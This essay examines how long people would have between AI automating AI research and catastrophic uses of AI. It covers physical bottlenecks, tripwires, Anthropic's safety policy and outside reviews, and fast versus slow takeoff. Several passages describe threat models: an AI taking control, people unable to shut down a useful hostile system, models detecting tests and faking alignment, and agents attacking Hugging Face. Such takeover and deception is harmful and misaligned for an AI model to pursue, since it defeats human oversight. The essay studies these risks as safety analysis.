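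The company could also oversee its AI without reading everything it wrote, by limiting its access and watching for unexpected payments or large data transfers. But somebody has to act on the warnings, and OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The AI would also depend on power stations and data centres that people run. Lermen accepts that people could still cut the power, although they would find it hard to coordinate, and that current models can't automate the supply chain for robots. Until AI became self-sufficient, this dependence would give people a lot of control over an AI they recognised as hostile, but much less protection from one that seemed useful, because they would want to keep it running.

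Physical bottlenecks therefore can't guarantee a minimum time before people lose control of AI. An AI's attempt to take control could still be slow or unlikely to succeed. Much would depend on how closely companies watched their systems and whether they were willing to shut down a profitable one.

### Which delays shrink as AI improves

Delays that come from a lack of skill or knowledge should shrink the most, while those that come from physical processes should last longer.

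| Cause of delay | Effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise, poor planning and avoidable mistakes | Shrinks quickly |
| Experiments on questions similar to ones people have already answered | Can disappear |
| Experiments on unfamiliar questions | Shrinks as AI collects data and needs fewer attempts |
| Waiting for living things to grow or patients to respond | Remains unless AI finds an early sign or another route |
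| Too few factories and machines | Shrinks later, as robots build more |
| Scarce materials under guard | Remains unless AI finds a substitute, an easier way to make them or a way past the guards |
| The need for people's permission or help | Shrinks if AI can persuade or deceive them, but remains where they check carefully |

Even delays that look permanent may not last. The first American plants for enriching uranium were enormous and used as much electricity as a large city. Human engineers, without help from AI, later developed gas centrifuges that did the same work with a small fraction of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide.

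## How far can a safety plan rely on the interval?

Some safety plans implicitly depend on the interval. For example, a government may put off expensive defences until AI has automated AI research, because it expects to have a few more years before anyone can do great harm with the results. This works only if the interval is long enough in every field that could produce a catastrophe, somebody notices when it begins, and people use the time well.

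### One short delay is enough

Suppose a plan needs two years between research automation and the first catastrophic use of AI. Such a use could come from any of four fields, and each has an 80 percent chance of taking at least two years. If the four delays are independent, the chance that they all last two years is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 percent. To give the plan an 80 percent chance of getting its two years, each field would need about a 95 percent chance of taking that long.

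The delays probably share some causes, though. Slow AI research, for instance, would hold back every field that needs better AI. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the research span alone lasts two years, and that if it doesn't, each field's own bottlenecks still have a 50 percent chance of causing a long enough delay. Each field then has the same 80 percent chance as before, but the chance that all four delays hold rises to 62.5 percent. If all four had exactly the same causes, that chance would be 80 percent, the maximum.

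| Causes of the four delays | All four hold | Some hold | None holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 59% | 0.2% |
| Partly shared | 62.5% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Entirely shared | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Shared causes make the plan more likely to succeed, but they also make its failures worse. If the delays are independent, a government will usually face only one or two dangers early and can concentrate on those. But if the delays share a cause, a single mistake about the speed of AI research could expose the government to all four dangers at once.

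The percentages are invented, but they show why someone can be fairly confident about each field and still have good reason to doubt the plan. The average delay can also mislead. If the delays in four fields are zero, one, five and ten years, the average is four years, but a plan that needs a delay in every field would have no time.

A delay of zero is realistic, since AI learned to write exploits before it could automate AI research. A plan that needs a delay for every kind of hacking has already failed. But people can recover from most hacking, so a planner should look for the shortest delay among irreversible dangers. One of these is an AI system taking control, which it might be able to do before any new weapons are developed.

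### Noticing in time

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two conditions, either of which would lead the company to consider its research automated or close to it. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", in which AI's overall abilities improve at least twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly explains a large part of the increase and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

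Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain in effective compute. If better algorithms and more compute each used to triple effective compute every year, the combined gain was ninefold, and fitting two years of that progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain. A company could double its pace while people still did essential parts of the research, so this condition can give some warning before the interval begins.

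The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up of the company's research at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

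By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it.

The disagreement is partly about measurement. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold of two, so Anthropic may or may not have passed it. If the margin of error stayed proportionally the same, the main estimate would have to rise from 1.9 to about 2.5 before the whole interval lay above two. A company that waited for that much certainty would respond late, so it would be better to act once there is a substantial chance that the threshold has been passed. The word "plausible" in Anthropic's policy partly allows for this.

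Outside review also takes time. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date that the risk report covered. A delay that long would take up about 15 percent of a two-year interval, but more than 60 percent of a six-month one. It also matters more as research speeds up, because at twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

Outsiders may not know which models exist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August document revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute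 for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Someone who followed only released models, or only general benchmarks, would have missed the gain most relevant to research automation.

The company itself can overlook problems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's models accidentally had internet access during hacking tests, which the company noticed only when it reviewed old records after the OpenAI incident. Anthropic was already trying to monitor the systems involved in both failures.

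METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field. Outside reviewers can therefore catch weak arguments if they have other evidence to compare them with.

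### Indicators and tripwires

Governments could watch for signs of automation themselves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on this that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this justified preparing now. They worried most about a company's research speeding up enormously in secret, with outsiders seeing little until the resulting systems start to act in the world.

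Toner and colleagues group the indicators into measures of general ability, tests of AI-research skills and signs from inside companies. General measures are the easiest to get, but Model 2 shows they can miss progress in research. Tests of research skills are more relevant, but they stop being useful once models score near the top, as Anthropic's best tests already have. The most direct signs, such as how much research AI does unsupervised, are in company records.

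Even complete records might not settle the argument, because people interpret them according to different ideas of how research works. If AI does 90 percent of a company's research next year, one person will conclude that AI will soon do the last 10 percent too, and another that the last 10 percent is the bottleneck. They may not find out who is right until the acceleration has either happened or stopped.

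A government doesn't have to settle this if it agrees in advance what it will do when AI reaches a particular ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calls such abilities *tripwires*. Each belongs to an if-then commitment: if a model has the ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if they are not. He suggests six tripwires:

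- helping a non-expert to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective;
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's hacking;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

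Karnofsky looked for AI capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and that would be difficult to protect against. Without protections, each capability also had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out dangers like fraud that banks and other institutions could contain after the first few incidents.

Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For a biological weapon, the test might be whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is just as difficult as making one. The 2025 trial with 153 novices came close to this for part of the work. Easier tests are reassuring only while models fail them. A model that passes the limit eval may still not be dangerous in practice, but no further test could show that, so he would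 act as though the model probably were dangerous.

Tripwires in each field reduce the need to predict how long the interval will be. But a tripwire for making a weapon goes off when AI has the expertise, which leaves only the execution span for a response. The tripwire for AI research can give earlier warning, though it doesn't show which danger will come first. A plan needs both kinds of tripwire, and the tests that trigger them need to be quick. During a fast takeoff, a model could be several generations old by the end of an eight-week trial like the one with novices.

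### When the warning comes

If Anthropic decides it has crossed its threshold for automated research, it does not have to slow down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits instead to pursuing goals in a public safety roadmap. Under the July policy, it would look for unconventional ways to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. These steps could make automated research safer but wouldn't necessarily lengthen the interval.

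According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model above a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It replaced that promise with a less strict policy in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors kept advancing. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It will follow stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a reasonable answer to competition, but it means that a warning at one company may not lead any company to slow down.

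Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with good release decisions so far, and Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview when it proved so good at hacking. Anthropic lost some customers for a while by doing so, but it could lose its lead by pausing automated research, so a good record on releases is only weak evidence that it would pause.

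### More time for what?

Even if everyone notices the interval, it helps only if protection improves quickly enough during it. Lermen argues that automation will speed up AI capabilities research much more than *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

His main reason is that an AI can easily check whether it has made another AI more capable. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. A model can't fix these problems by pretending to be capable. Researchers have few comparable tests for honesty or for not seeking power, and a model might do well on them by pretending to have those traits.

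Models can often detect when someone is testing them. In tests of Mythos Preview, about 1 percent of transcripts mentioned that the situation might be a test, but tools that examined the model's internal activity found signs of this suspicion in 29 percent. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved modestly more often. An automated researcher could therefore improve a model's test results without making it equally well behaved elsewhere, though these findings don't prove that Mythos Preview was hiding harmful goals.

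Alignment research also has to settle questions that have no agreed answer, such as what an AI should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Lermen adds that training a model in useful skills can also give it dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from a model with safeguards, and the open models became better at dangerous chemistry too.

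AI can speed up safety work as well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have already beaten human experts on one safety problem in *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. But researchers can score the result by how well the stronger model performs, so this success fits Lermen's argument as well as theirs. It shows that AI can accelerate the parts of safety research that people have turned into measurable tasks. Turning more of the research into such tasks may therefore be one of the most valuable things to do before the interval begins.

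How much the asymmetry matters depends on how much safety research people need. Suppose automation makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research four times as fast. Two years then bring twenty years of capability progress and eight years of alignment progress. If making AI safe requires a fixed eight years of alignment work, two years are enough. But if every large advance in capability creates new alignment problems, the researchers will fall further behind for as long as the interval lasts.

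Many defences, such as repairing software and improving ventilation, don't depend on alignment research, so Lermen's argument doesn't apply to them. But they also take time. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so many preparations have to start before dangerous capabilities arrive. If a safeguard takes three years and the interval lasts two, work on it has to begin a year before research is automated. If automation comes at the end of 2027, work has to begin by the end of 2026.

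People may also pay less attention as the interval goes on. Lermen notes that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it. This could happen within months at a company whose automated researchers keep producing good results, even if it started with strict reviews.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff gives people more chances to learn from AI that is dangerous but not yet overwhelming. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published its investigation the next month. In a fast takeoff, the first incident of that kind might involve a system that people could not stop.

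A slow takeoff may create more opportunities for something to go wrong. If it has twenty steps, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 33 percent. If people learn enough from each step to make the next one a fifth less risky, the total falls to about 9 percent. A single leap with a 20 percent risk would be safer than the slow takeoff without learning, but more dangerous than the one with it.

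The case for going slowly depends on whether lessons from one system still apply to the next. Methods for securing computers and logging what AI does probably transfer well. Evidence that a weak model is harmless may not, because a stronger one might be able to deceive its supervisors. A long run of harmless models could even make people careless, or so dependent on AI that they would be unwilling to turn it off.

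A slow takeoff also gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. In a three-year takeoff, criminals and small states could therefore have most of the new abilities before the takeoff ended. In a three-month takeoff, the leading company might finish before any open model matched the abilities the company started with. Fewer people could then misuse AI, but the company or its government might gain power that nobody else could check, so the slower spread would be an advantage only if they could be trusted.

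Another argument is that people should want AGI soon, because a slow takeoff is safer and waiting makes a fast one more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this case from statements by OpenAI's leaders. On this argument, waiting would bring more companies into the race, making coordination harder. It would also build up a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that would let AI improve abruptly once someone discovered how to use them well. The paper's authors don't fully accept the argument, and they concede that a late, slow takeoff would be best if people could choose it.

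Another part of the argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to regulate only what already exists. It may therefore make sense to give up some time now to gain more during takeoff.

A reader of the essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can build AGI sooner, but that doesn't guarantee a slower takeoff. If the technology allows a software intelligence explosion, hurrying would leave less time before the takeoff and add little or none during it.

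Recent events also weaken the argument. It assumes that today's small group of companies can coordinate, but Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because of competition within that group. The overhang is also no longer small if one company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers once AI is good enough.

Another reader guessed that faster development trades six months now for three months later. That trade only helps if a later month is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. This may be true for alignment, for which a third reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable. It is much less likely for building vaccine factories or replacing old encryption, where a month of work achieves about as much before takeoff as during it, so the trade would lose three months.

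The usefulness of the interval also depends on what causes the delay. Two years of slow AI research would let people study moderately capable systems and correct them. If AI instead became superhuman within months, and only the need for factories and laboratories delayed new weapons, people would spend most of those two years alongside systems they might not understand or control. These systems could be a powerful help with defences, but only if people could trust them. Deliberately pacing automated research, as Fist and colleagues propose, would give people more time with moderately capable systems without bringing AGI forward.
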